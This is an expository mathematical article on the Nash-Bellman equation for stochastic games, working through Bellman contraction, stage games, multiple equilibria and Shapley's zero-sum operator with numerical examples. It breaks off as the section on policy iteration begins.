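# The Nash-Bellman equation for stochastic dynamic games: how value and Q-functions generalise from single agents to equilibria

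## Background: one decision-maker, one-shot games and stochastic games

The Nash-Bellman equation is a condition on the values of states in a stochastic game, a model in which several players act at every step, each receives their own reward, and their joint action changes a shared state. It combines the Bellman equation from the theory of sequential decisions with the Nash equilibrium from game theory. The Bellman equation relates a state's value for a single decision-maker to the values of the states that can follow it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the Nash-Bellman equation, a state's value to each player is that player's payoff at a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game whose payoffs include the discounted value of the next state. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* cites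 applications of stochastic games in advertising and pricing, fisheries, inspection and game-playing software.

### A single decision-maker

A Markov decision process describes one agent acting over time under uncertainty. It consists of states s, actions a, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, a transition rule P(s'|s,a) giving the probability that state s' comes next, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The process is called Markov because the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of its discounted total reward, r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, this total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which the lecture notes *MDP Basics* call the effective horizon. When γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is ten steps.

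Under a stationary policy π, the probability of each action depends only on the current state. Each policy has a value function V(s), the expected discounted total reward from state s onward, and a Q-function Q(s,a), the expected discounted total reward when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards.

To find the best policy one could list every feasible plan, compute what each returns and keep the winner. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, rejected this because the number of plans explodes with the number of steps, and because under uncertainty a decision fixes only a distribution over outcomes. All an agent needs, he argued, is a rule that gives the decision for the state it is in now. His principle of optimality then supplies a recursion: whatever the first decision, the decisions after it must themselves be optimal from the state it leads to. For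 the discounted process this gives the Bellman optimality equation,

V(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s') }, for every state s.

The bracket is the optimal Q(s,a), so V(s) = max_a Q(s,a), and substituting this on the right gives the same equation in terms of Q:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) max_a' Q(s',a').

The unknown function appears on both sides, so neither line is yet a formula for anything. A small example shows what solving it involves. A machine is either good or worn, and γ = 0.9. An operator can run a good machine gently, which earns 2 and keeps it good, or hard, which earns 3 and wears it out. A worn machine can keep running for a reward of 1, or the operator can repair it, which earns nothing and makes it good again. The solution is V(good) = 20 and V(worn) = 18:

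| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | run gently | 2 | good | 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 |
| good | run hard | 3 | worn | 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2 |
| worn | keep running | 1 | worn | 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2 |
| worn | repair | 0 | good | 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 |

In each state, the larger Q-value equals the V used to compute the table, so V satisfies the equation. In both states, the action with the higher immediate reward is the worse choice.

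### Why the single-agent equation has exactly one solution

Write T for the map that takes any function V on the states to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so that the equation reads V = TV. Measure the distance between two functions U and W by their largest gap in any state, ‖U − W‖. For a fixed state and action, replacing U by W inside the bracket changes it by γ times a weighted average of the gaps U(s') − W(s'), hence by at most γ‖U − W‖. And if two lists of numbers differ entry by entry by at most d, their maxima differ by at most d. Together,

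‖TU − TW‖ ≤ γ ‖U − W‖.

So T is a contraction, meaning the distance between any two outputs is at most γ < 1 times the distance between their inputs. If U and W are both solutions, then ‖U − W‖ = ‖TU − TW‖ ≤ γ‖U − W‖, so U = W. A solution exists because, from any starting point U, the steps in the sequence U, TU, T(TU), … shrink geometrically, so the sequence converges, and its limit solves the equation. Computing the solution this way is called value iteration, and after k rounds the error is at most γ^k times the initial error.

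In *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, Neyman derives the same inequality from two properties of T. Raising the value of some future states never lowers TV, and raising all of them by a constant c raises TV by exactly γc. Since W lies between U − ‖U − W‖ and U + ‖U − W‖, TW lies within γ‖U − W‖ of TU.

On the machine, value iteration from zero gives the pairs (3, 1), (4.7, 2.7) and (6.23, 4.23) for the good and worn states in its first three rounds. The errors are 17, 15.3 and 13.77, and they fall below 0.1 after fifty rounds. The policy settles much sooner, because one step of lookahead from the first-round values (3, 1) already selects running gently and repairing, and this choice stays the same in every later round.

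A policy that takes a maximising action in each state has V as its value function, and no other strategy does better, even one that randomises or remembers the whole past. Under any strategy, the reward now plus the discounted V of the next state is on average at most the V of the current state. Adding these inequalities over time with weights γ^t cancels every V term except the first, so the total expected discounted reward is at most V(s). Neyman credits David Blackwell with the result that in a finite process a single pure stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. An agent that knows Q can find such a policy by taking the action with the highest Q-value in its current state, without using r or P.

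### One-shot games

In a one-shot game, n players each choose one action simultaneously. The outcome is a joint action a = (a_i, a_-i), where a_i is player i's action and a_-i is the actions of all the other players. Each player has a payoff for every joint action, so a two-player game can be written as a table with both players' payoffs in each cell. A pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. Players compare mixed strategies by expected payoff.

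A Nash equilibrium is a choice of one strategy per player such that no player can raise their own expected payoff by switching while the others keep their strategies. Checking for an equilibrium only requires considering switches to pure strategies, because a mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its actions. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies.

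A Nash equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma in *Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers*, with the numbers read as losses, two prisoners lose 4 each if both confess and 0.5 each if both keep quiet. If only one confesses, he loses nothing and the other loses 6. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess. The lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I* list correlated equilibrium, Pareto-optimality and social welfare alongside Nash equilibrium as standards for joint behaviour.

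Zero-sum games, in which one of two players gains exactly what the other loses, have more structure. Suppose player 1 receives these amounts from player 2:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

With pure strategies, the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee is −1, while the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 is 1. Mixed strategies close this gap, because if player 1 plays Top with probability 2/5, the expected payoff is 1/5 against either column, and if player 2 plays Left with probability 2/5, player 1's expected payoff is 1/5 from either row. The minimax value of the game is therefore 1/5, which is both the most player 1 can guarantee and the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. According to the history in *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two amounts are equal in two-person zero-sum games.

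A zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but they all give player 1 this same value. At an equilibrium with payoff v, player 1 cannot get more than v against player 2's strategy, so player 2 can hold player 1 to at most v. Player 2 cannot push the payoff below v against player 1's strategy, so player 1 can guarantee at least v.

Without the zero-sum condition they can. In the Battle of the Sexes two people want to meet but prefer different places:

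| | Player 2 goes north | Player 2 goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes north | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 goes south | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both players going north is an equilibrium with payoffs (2, 1), and both going south is another with payoffs (1, 2). In a third, each player goes to the place they prefer with probability 2/3, so they often miss each other and each has an expected payoff of only 2/3. A game like this has no single "equilibrium payoff" for player 1 without a rule for choosing among the three equilibria.

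### Stochastic games

A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, has a payoff table for each state, and the players' actions affect which state comes next. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player i = 1, …, n, a reward r_i(s,a) for each player in state s under joint action a, a transition rule P(s'|s,a), and a discount factor γ. At each step, all players see the state, choose actions simultaneously and receive their own rewards, and the next state is drawn from P(·|s,a). In a general-sum game, the rewards are unrestricted. A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is a repeated one-shot game.

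When every player i follows a stationary policy π_i, player i's value function and joint-action Q-function satisfy

Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_i(s') and V_i(s) = Σ_a π_1(a_1|s) ⋯ π_n(a_n|s) Q_i(s,a).

The Q-function now takes the joint action, since the other players' actions affect both the reward and the next state. For fixed policies these equations are linear in V_i and have exactly one solution. Neyman gives this solution in closed form for a single decision-maker and notes that the formula applies to every stochastic game. Evaluating given policies is therefore the same kind of problem with many players as with one, but choosing policies is harder.

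Stochastic games are as old as the single-agent theory. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced them for two players with opposed interests, and according to Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, this was the first general dynamic model of a game. The German review of *Stochastic Games* describes a game without a discount factor, in which the players move among finitely many positions. After each pair of choices, one player pays the other, and play either stops or continues from a new position, with probabilities that depend on what they chose. If the chance of continuing is always γ, play continues for t further steps with probability γ^t, so stopping gives the same expected total payment as discounting by γ. Shapley proved that such a game has a value and that both players have optimal stationary strategies.

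Shapley's paper appeared in October 1953, four years before Bellman's book *Dynamic Programming*, though Bellman had published a first note on the theory in 1952. In a 1954 article, Bellman treats a "game of survival", in which two players with limited money repeat a zero-sum game until one is ruined. He writes the probability that the first player wins as a recursion with a max-min where the single-agent equation has a max, and he refers the reader to Shapley. In a footnote he adds that the approach extends to games that are not zero-sum.

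Neyman points out that if all players except i fix stationary policies, player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process, a fact that much of the later theory depends on. Averaging over the others' actions turns r_i and P into a reward and a transition rule that depend only on the state and a_i. All of the single-agent theory then applies to player i's best reply, so a pure stationary best reply exists. But the decision process changes whenever another player changes policy.

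For example, suppose two operators share the machine. Each earns 2 for running it gently and 3 for running it hard, and it stays good only if both run it gently. A worn machine spends one step in repair, during which both earn nothing. Judged by immediate rewards alone, running hard is better whatever the other operator does. The textbook chapter *Stochastic games* describes a two-state game with a similar problem, where playing the equilibrium of one state's reward table can move the players into a state they never leave.

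When future rewards count, the first operator's best policy depends on the partner's. If the partner is always gentle, the first operator's values are again 20 and 18, and running gently is worth 20, against 19.2 for running hard. If the partner always runs hard, the machine wears out whatever the first operator does. Running hard is then worth 3/(1 − 0.81), about 15.8, against 14.8 for one gentle turn followed by hard running. Each policy is therefore the best reply to a partner who follows the same policy.

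Such effects arise only when the players' actions affect the transitions. In the experiment in *Strategic complexity and cognitive skills affect brain response in interactive decision-making*, subjects played a random sequence of Prisoner's Dilemmas and Battles of the Sexes, and their actions did not affect which game came next. As long as everyone uses a stationary policy, future payoffs in such a game add the same amount to every cell of a player's payoff table, so they do not change its equilibria.

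### Four properties of the single-agent equation

The proofs for one agent all go through the maximum over actions, which always exists, has a single value, and never magnifies a difference between its inputs. With several players an equilibrium payoff takes the place of the maximum, and four facts need new proofs or fail:

1. A solution exists: some function V satisfies the Bellman equation.
2. The solution is unique, so a state has one optimal value.
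3. Iteration reaches the solution from any first guess, with an error that shrinks by at least the factor γ in each round.
4. Q determines the policy: taking an action with the highest Q-value in each state is optimal, and the agent needs no other information.

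## What the Nash-Bellman equation says

Each player's best policy depends on the other players' policies, so the n players' problems cannot be solved separately. The Nash-Bellman equation requires each player's policy to be a best response to the others'.

### From one player's problem to a stage game

Suppose every player except i has settled on a stationary policy. Write π_-i(a_-i|s) for the probability that they play a_-i in state s, which is the product of their separate probabilities. Player i then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with r_i and P averaged over the others' actions. Its Bellman optimality equation is

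V_i(s) = max_{a_i} { Σ_{a_-i} π_-i(a_-i|s) r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_s' Σ_{a_-i} π_-i(a_-i|s) P(s'|s,a) V_i(s') }.

The same weights appear in both terms, so the average can move to the front:

V_i(s) = max_{a_i} Σ_{a_-i} π_-i(a_-i|s) { r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_i(s') }.

The bracket now holds one number for each joint action a, and the others' behaviour in state s no longer enters it. That number is the joint-action Q-function Q_i(s,a), so the Bellman equation shortens to

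V_i(s) = max_{a_i} Σ_{a_-i} π_-i(a_-i|s) Q_i(s,a_i,a_-i).

Q_i accounts for everything that happens after the current step, so player i faces a one-shot problem in state s. The payoff table is Q_i(s,·), the other players mix according to π_-i(·|s), and V_i(s) is player i's expected payoff from a best reply.

If each player's policy attains the maximum in that player's own equation, then in every state s the players' mixed strategies are best replies to one another in the one-shot game with payoffs Q_1(s,·), …, Q_n(s,·). They therefore form a Nash equilibrium of that game, which is called the stage game at s. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games* (2022) calls it the "auxiliary stage-game".

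### Why Q takes the joint action

A single agent's Q-function has one entry per action in each state, while player i's Q-function in a game has one entry per joint action (a_i, a_-i). Once the values of the next states are given, these entries stay the same whatever the others do in s, so a single table is enough to test any candidate combination of strategies. *Markov (aka stochastic) games* (Farina, 2024) works with a function of player i's own action, the expected total reward when player i starts with a_i and everybody otherwise follows given policies. This function is the average of Q_i(s,a_i,a_-i) over the others' actions, so it depends on their policies, which the equation has to determine.

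The drawback of joint-action tables is their size. With ten players who have two actions each, the tables contain 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 numbers per state, compared with 20 for tables over each player's own actions.

Q_i has an entry even for joint actions that no equilibrium includes. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) defines the entry for a joint action a as the expected total reward when the players take a now and follow their equilibrium policies afterwards. A low entry may therefore be due to bad equilibrium policies rather than a bad choice of a.

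### The equation

Write Q(s,a), r(s,a) and V(s) for the vectors that list the n players' Q-functions, rewards and values. The Nash operator, Nash_a, takes n payoff functions of a joint action, finds a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game they form, and returns the players' expected payoffs there. With it, the n separate equations become one:

V(s) = Nash_a Q(s,a) = Nash_a { r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s') }, for every state s.

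This is the Nash-Bellman equation. Its unknowns, n numbers per state, appear on both sides. With one player, Nash_a is a maximum and the equation becomes the Bellman optimality equation. With γ = 0, the bracket is the reward table of state s, and V(s) is an equilibrium payoff of the game defined by that table alone.

Without the operator, the equation reads as follows. For each state s there are mixed strategies π_1(·|s), …, π_n(·|s) such that every player i has

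Σ_a π_1(a_1|s) ⋯ π_n(a_n|s) Q_i(s,a) = V_i(s), and

Σ_{a_-i} π_-i(a_-i|s) Q_i(s,a_i,a_-i) ≤ V_i(s) for every action a_i.

The equality makes V_i(s) the payoff from the strategies, and the inequalities rule out a profitable switch. *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data* (Pérolat, Strub and colleagues, 2016) defines equilibrium by the same two conditions. A single function v must solve both the linear equation for the value of the joint policy and the Bellman equation for each player's best reply.

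Checking these conditions is much less work than checking the definition of an equilibrium directly. In a game with ten states and four actions per state, a player has 4^10 = 1,048,576 pure stationary policies, and the definition requires that none of them does better than the proposed one. The equation replaces these comparisons with 40 inequalities per player.

In a turn-based game, only one player has a choice in each state. That player picks an action that maximises their own Q_i(s,·), and every other player receives their own Q-value for that action. The operator can still have several values, because the player in control may be indifferent between one action that gives the others 0 and another that gives them 5.

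### The name, and other names for the same thing

Casgrain, Ning and Jaimungal (2019) introduced the name in *Deep Q-Learning for Nash Equilibria*. They wanted conditions that are easier to verify than the definition of an equilibrium, and derived the equation as above. Their players choose from continuous action sets, follow deterministic policies and may each have their own discount factor, which does not change the derivation. They define the Nash operator for payoff functions that are concave in each player's own action, and assume the equilibrium is unique. Welsh, Grover and Jaimungal (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets*, credit them with the name and state the uniqueness assumption explicitly.

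Concavity does not imply this assumption. Suppose player 1 receives −(a_1 − a_2)² + a_2 and player 2 receives −(a_1 − a_2)² + a_1, where a_1 and a_2 are real numbers. Each payoff is concave in the player's own action, yet every pair with a_1 = a_2 is an equilibrium, and each player's payoff there equals the common action.

The object is older than the name. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, had agents keep Q-functions over joint actions and update them as if play at the next state were a Nash equilibrium of the current Q-values. The corresponding fixed point, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes it, involves Q alone:

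Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) Nash_i(Q(s',·)),

where Nash_i is player i's component of the Nash operator. The survey calls the solution "Nash Q-values". Substituting V(s') for Nash(Q(s',·)) gives the equation in V again. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) treats it as one case of a "generalized Bellman equation", in which an unspecified solution concept stands where Nash stands here.

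Economists usually name the policies rather than the equation, calling them a Markov perfect equilibrium. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, informally describe a Markov strategy as one that depends only on payoff-relevant past events. When all states are payoff-relevant, "Markov perfect equilibrium" often means the same as "stationary equilibrium", according to the *Stationary equilibrium* page in the documentation of sGameSolver, a program that computes such equilibria.

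### A game with exactly three solutions

Two players share a resource. In state A each of them either restrains or takes, with these consequences:

| Joint action in A | Rewards | Probability of staying in A |
|---|---|---|
| both restrain | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| one takes | 3 for the taker, 0 for the other | 1/2 |
| both take | 1 and 1 | 0 |

In the only other state, the reward is 0 at every step, so its value is 0. Let γ = 0.8 and write v_i for V_i(A). Player i's Q-values in A are then 2 + 0.8 v_i if both restrain, 3 + 0.4 v_i if only player i takes, 0.4 v_i if only the other takes, and 1 if both take.

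If the other player restrains, restraining is better for player i than taking by (2 + 0.8 v_i) − (3 + 0.4 v_i) = 0.4 v_i − 1. The difference is the same if the other player takes. So whatever the other player does, player i strictly prefers to restrain if v_i is above 2.5, strictly prefers to take if v_i is below 2.5, and is indifferent if v_i is exactly 2.5.

If both values are above 2.5, the only stage equilibrium is for both players to restrain. The equation then becomes v_i = 2 + 0.8 v_i, so v_i = 10, which is above 2.5 as assumed.

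If both are below 2.5, both players take and v_i = 1, which is consistent too.

If v_1 is above 2.5 and v_2 below it, player 1 restrains and player 2 takes. Then v_1 = 0.4 v_1, so v_1 = 0, which contradicts the assumption. The case with the players' roles reversed fails in the same way.

The remaining case is that some player's value, say v_1, is exactly 2.5. Let q be the probability that player 2 restrains. Player 1 gets 4 if player 2 restrains and 1 if player 2 takes, so 1 + 3q on average. This equals 2.5 only if q = 1/2. Player 2 randomises only when indifferent, so v_2 = 2.5 as well. The same calculation with the roles swapped shows that player 1 also restrains with probability 1/2.

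The equation therefore has exactly three solutions at A, in which both players have the same value of 10, 2.5 or 1. Each solution, combined with the rewards, gives a different stage game.

| V(A) | Q if both restrain | Q of a lone taker | Q of a lone restrainer | Q if both take | Equilibria of the stage game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | both restrain |
| 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | every pair of strategies |
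| 1 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 1 | both take |

When V(A) = 1, the stage game is a prisoner's dilemma, as it would be on the rewards alone. Two players who restrained forever would get 10 each, but the entry for "both restrain" is only 2.8, because it is calculated from a reward of 2 now and both players taking from the next step on. The Q-function therefore depends on the particular solution as well as the game.

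The three solutions are isolated from one another. This is typical, since Doraszelski and Escobar (2009) prove in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games* that almost all finite games have finitely many Markov perfect equilibria. Games that were not designed to illustrate multiple equilibria can still have them. For example, one of the two small grid games in Hu and Wellman's experiments has three different equilibrium Q-functions.

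### V(s) is among the Nash payoffs

The middle solution exposes a weakness in writing the equation with an equals sign. When V(A) = (2.5, 2.5), each player's payoff in the stage game depends only on what the other does. Every pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium, and the equilibrium payoffs fill the whole square from (1, 1) to (4, 4). "The" Nash payoff of this game does not exist. The exact statement is

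V(s) ∈ Nash_a { r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s') }, for every state s,

where Nash_a now stands for the set of all equilibrium payoff vectors of the stage game. The vector (2.5, 2.5) belongs to the square, so it solves the equation.

One could keep the equals sign by adding a selection rule, a fixed way of choosing one equilibrium when there are several. But a rule can remove solutions. Suppose it always picks an equilibrium with the highest total payoff. At (2.5, 2.5) it picks the one with payoffs (4, 4), so the two sides of the equation no longer agree, and only the solutions 10 and 1 are left. Mixing with probability 1/2 is still an equilibrium of the game, because the rule does not change the game.

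If every stage game has a unique equilibrium, as Casgrain and colleagues assume, the two ways of writing the equation coincide. But the equation can have more than one solution even when the stage games at each solution have unique equilibria. Both V(A) = 10 and V(A) = 1 solve the equation, and at each value the stage game has a single equilibrium, in which both players strictly prefer their actions.

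Casgrain and colleagues also conclude that applying the Nash operator to Q is enough to find the equilibrium policies. The middle solution shows how much this depends on their assumption. In its stage game, player 1 restraining and player 2 taking is an equilibrium with payoffs (1, 4). As a stationary policy, however, it gives player 1 nothing, and player 1 would do better to take and collect 1. Only stage equilibria whose payoffs equal V(s) belong to a solution, and here the only one is the pair of even mixtures.

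### Solutions and stationary equilibria are the same

A stationary Nash equilibrium is a set of stationary policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy, whatever the starting state. The policies π form such an equilibrium, with V_i as player i's value function, exactly when V solves the Nash-Bellman equation with stage equilibria π(·|s).

Start from a solution V and its stage equilibria. The payoff equality says that V_i(s) is the average of r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_i(s') over the joint actions that π produces. This is the linear equation for evaluating a fixed policy, which has exactly one solution, so V_i is the value function of π for player i. Because each π_i(·|s) is also a best reply in the stage game, V_i satisfies

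V_i(s) = max_{a_i} Σ_{a_-i} π_-i(a_-i|s) Q_i(s,a_i,a_-i).

This is the Bellman optimality equation of the decision process that player i faces when the others follow π_-i. Its unique solution is the highest value player i can get against them. Since π_i achieves it, player i has no profitable deviation. Farina stresses that this covers all deviations, including policies that depend on the history of play.

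The stage games test only one change of action, followed by a return to π, but this is enough because if no single deviation benefits a player, no longer one does either. In the restrain-or-take game with V(A) = 10, a player who takes for k steps against a partner who always restrains, and then restrains for good, gets 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 for k = 1, 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8 for k = 2, and 5.32 for k = 3. The value keeps falling with each extra step of taking, towards 5 for a player who takes for ever.

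The general reason is that a long deviation can be undone one departure at a time, starting from the last. If a plan departs from π_i at finitely many steps, then at the last departure the player changes one action and returns to π_i. The stage game covers this case, so cancelling that departure cannot lower the payoff. The same reasoning then applies to the departure before it, and so on until none is left. If a plan has infinitely many departures, following it for T steps and then returning to π_i changes only rewards multiplied by γ^T or smaller factors. So if the original plan gained anything, the shortened plan would also gain something for large enough T, which is impossible because it has finitely many departures.

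Conversely, let π be a stationary Nash equilibrium with value functions V_i, and let Q be computed from them. By the evaluation equation, the expected payoff to player i of π(·|s) in the stage game at s is V_i(s). If π(·|s) were not an equilibrium of this stage game, some player i would have an action a_i with an expected payoff above V_i(s) against π_-i(·|s). Starting in s, that player could play a_i once, return to π_i, and get more than V_i(s), which contradicts the assumption that π is an equilibrium.

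The player can also gain by deviating to a stationary policy. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, let the deviating player use a_i on every visit to s and follow π_i elsewhere. Taking one step of this new policy and then following π_i is worth at least V_i in every state and strictly more in s. Replacing the later steps by the new policy, one after another, never lowers these values, so the new policy does at least as well as π_i in every state and strictly better from s.

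The equivalence requires the strategies to be a Nash equilibrium from every starting state. If the restrain-or-take game started in its worthless state, play would never reach A, so any behaviour in A would be part of a Nash equilibrium for that start, though only three ways of behaving there solve the equation. Jin and colleagues show that for exact equilibria the starting distribution doesn't matter as long as it gives every state a positive probability.

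The Nash-Bellman equation also has approximate versions. If no player can gain more than (1−γ)ε by changing one action in any state, then no player can gain more than ε by switching to another stationary policy, because a gain of δ at every step adds up to at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.8, small errors in the stage games can grow by a factor of five. Conversely, if play starts in a uniformly random state and no player can gain more than ε by switching policy, then no single change of action gains more than ε times the number of states, because a gain of δ in one state raises the player's expected value by at least δ divided by the number of states.

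The equivalence concerns stationary equilibria, and a game can have others. In the restrain-or-take game, suppose the players' strategies are for player 1 to restrain and player 2 to take on the first step. If they do this and the game stays in A, both restrain from then on. If they play any other joint action and the game stays in A, both take from then on. Player 1 gets 0.4 × 10 = 4 and would get 1 by taking. Player 2 gets 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 and would get 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 by restraining. Neither player gains by deviating, at the first step or later, but the values (4, 7) do not solve the Nash-Bellman equation. The players' later actions depend on their first-step actions, which are not part of the state and are not payoff-relevant in Maskin and Tirole's terms.

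### A finite number of steps

The circularity disappears if the game ends after a known number of steps H. Values and policies then depend on the time t as well as the state, and *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) accordingly gives each step its own value functions and joint-action Q-functions. The equation becomes

V_t(s) ∈ Nash_a { r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s') }, with V_H(s) = 0.

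The right-hand side contains only values from the next step, so one backward sweep solves the equation. Farina describes this procedure, known as backward induction. It starts at t = H − 1. For each state s, it builds the stage game from the rewards and V_{t+1}, computes a Nash equilibrium, takes that equilibrium as the players' behaviour in s at time t, and records its payoffs as V_t(s). It then moves to t − 1. The full sweep solves one stage game per state and step. Because the total reward is a finite sum, γ may equal 1.

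The resulting policies form a Nash equilibrium by the same one-step argument as before. They are generally not stationary, because the best action depends on how much time remains. For example, the single operator of the machine with a good and a worn state runs it gently when many steps are left and hard on the last step.

The sweep still leaves a choice wherever a stage game has several equilibria, and this choice affects earlier states. Suppose player 1 first chooses whether to stop, which gives both players 1.5, or continue to a single round of the Battle of the Sexes, without discounting. If both players would go north in that round, with payoffs (2, 1), player 1 continues and the first state is worth (2, 1). If both would go south, with payoffs (1, 2), player 1 stops and the first state is worth (1.5, 1.5). Either choice gives an equilibrium of the whole game.

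A finite game is also a special case of the general equation. Welsh and colleagues, whose credit market model runs for a fixed number of periods, note that time can be included in the state. A state such as (A, t) can never recur, so the values can be computed in order. In the infinite restrain-or-take game, A can follow itself, so no such order exists.

The same game with H steps shows how much this matters. On the last step the future is worth nothing, so both players take and the value of A is 1. One step earlier the future value of A is 1, which is below 2.5, so both take and the value is again 1. The argument repeats back to the start. However large H is, the only outcome is that both take immediately, and the value of A is never 10 or 2.5. This happens because a player gains from restraint only if the other will restrain later, and no steps follow the last one.

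Jin and colleagues point out that the finite-horizon proof that an equilibrium exists does not directly carry over to an infinite horizon, which has no last step to start from. Fink and Takahashi nevertheless proved in 1964, using a fixed-point argument, that every finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium.

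## Opposed or shared rewards: where the recursion keeps its single-agent properties

In the restrain-or-take game, three different values of the same state satisfy the Nash-Bellman equation. When two players have exactly opposed rewards, the equation has only one solution, and value iteration finds it. When all players share one reward, maximising over their joint actions gives an equation with the same two properties, although the Nash-Bellman equation can also have other, worse solutions.

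### Shapley's operator

Suppose there are two players and r_2(s,a) = −r_1(s,a). Then V_2 = −V_1, so it is enough to follow player 1's reward and value, written r and V. The stage game at s is a table of the amounts that player 1 receives from player 2. All equilibria of such a table give player 1 the same payoff, its minimax value, so the Nash operator has a single output and the Nash-Bellman equation needs no selection rule:

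V(s) = val_a { r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s') }, for every state s.

This is Shapley's 1953 equation, and the map T from V to the right-hand side is the Shapley operator. Applying T takes one linear program per state, which finds the largest v such that some mixture over player 1's actions earns at least v against every action of player 2. The learning algorithm minimax-Q uses play to approximate the Q-function version of the equation, which has val(Q(s',·)) in place of V(s').

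The single-agent proof of contraction used one fact about the maximum: if two lists of numbers differ by at most d in every entry, so do their maxima. The minimax value has the same property. Let A and B be two tables of the same shape that differ by at most d in every cell, and let x be an optimal mixture for player 1 in A. Against any column, x earns at least val(A) in A, and so at least val(A) − d in B. Player 1 can therefore guarantee val(A) − d in B, which means val(B) ≥ val(A) − d. The same argument with A and B exchanged gives

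|val(A) − val(B)| ≤ max |a − b|,

where the maximum runs over the cells. If two value functions U and W differ by at most ‖U − W‖ in any state, the stage games built from them differ by at most γ‖U − W‖ in any cell. Hence ‖TU − TW‖ ≤ γ‖U − W‖, and T is a contraction with the same factor as for one agent.

So the equation has exactly one solution, and value iteration converges to it from any starting point. Player 1's value function in any stationary equilibrium solves the equation, so it is the same in every such equilibrium.

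The equilibria are also interchangeable. Suppose (π_1, π_2) and (σ_1, σ_2) are both stationary equilibria. They share the same V, so they have the same stage games. In each of these games, π_1 guarantees player 1 at least V(s), while σ_2 limits player 1 to at most V(s). So π_1 and σ_2 form an equilibrium of every stage game with payoff V(s), and by the equivalence between solutions and equilibria, they also form a stationary equilibrium. Each player can therefore pick an optimal policy without knowing which one the other has picked.

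The fourth single-agent property therefore holds in a modified form. Q still determines an optimal policy, but player 1 finds it by solving the linear program for Q(s,·) instead of taking the largest entry. If player 1 uses an approximation U that is within ε of V in every state, and plays optimally in the stage games built from U, the resulting policy guarantees at least V(s) − 2γε/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 18ε.

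The restriction to two players is essential, because any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game when we add a player who has no choices and whose reward is −(r_1 + r_2). The first two players face the same problem as before, so the equilibria are unchanged.

### An irrational value from rational data

Consider a game with one state that matters, and let γ = 0.5. If player 1 plays Top and player 2 plays Left, player 1 receives 1 and the state repeats. Bottom and Right also pay 1, but play then moves for good to a state worth nothing. The other two joint actions pay nothing and lead to the same worthless state. If v is the value of the first state, its stage game is:

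| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 + 0.5v | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 does best by playing Top with the probability p that earns the same against both columns, so p(1 + 0.5v) = 1 − p. This gives p = 1/(2 + 0.5v) and a stage value of (1 + 0.5v)/(2 + 0.5v). Value iteration from zero produces 0, 0.5, 0.556, 0.561, and so on. The limit satisfies v² + 3v − 2 = 0, so

v = (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.5616.

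The error falls about tenfold per round, much faster than the guaranteed halving, because v appears in only one cell and the players reach that cell with probability about 0.19.

√17 cannot be computed from the numbers in this game by a finite sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. This problem does not arise with a single agent, because the values of an optimal pure policy solve linear equations and so are rational whenever the data are. Solving a game with simultaneous moves therefore usually means approximating V to a chosen accuracy.

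The example also shows why a best reply is not enough. At the solution, player 1 plays Top and player 2 plays Left, each with probability 0.438. Against player 2's mixture, always playing Top also earns 0.5616. But if player 2 responded by always playing Right, player 1 would get nothing.

### Policy iteration

Value iteration updates value estimates and produces a policy only at the end. Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced for single agents in 1960, alternates between computing the value of the current policy and improving that policy by one step of lookahead. With two players, "the value of the current policy" can be defined in more than one way, and the definition determines whether the method converges.

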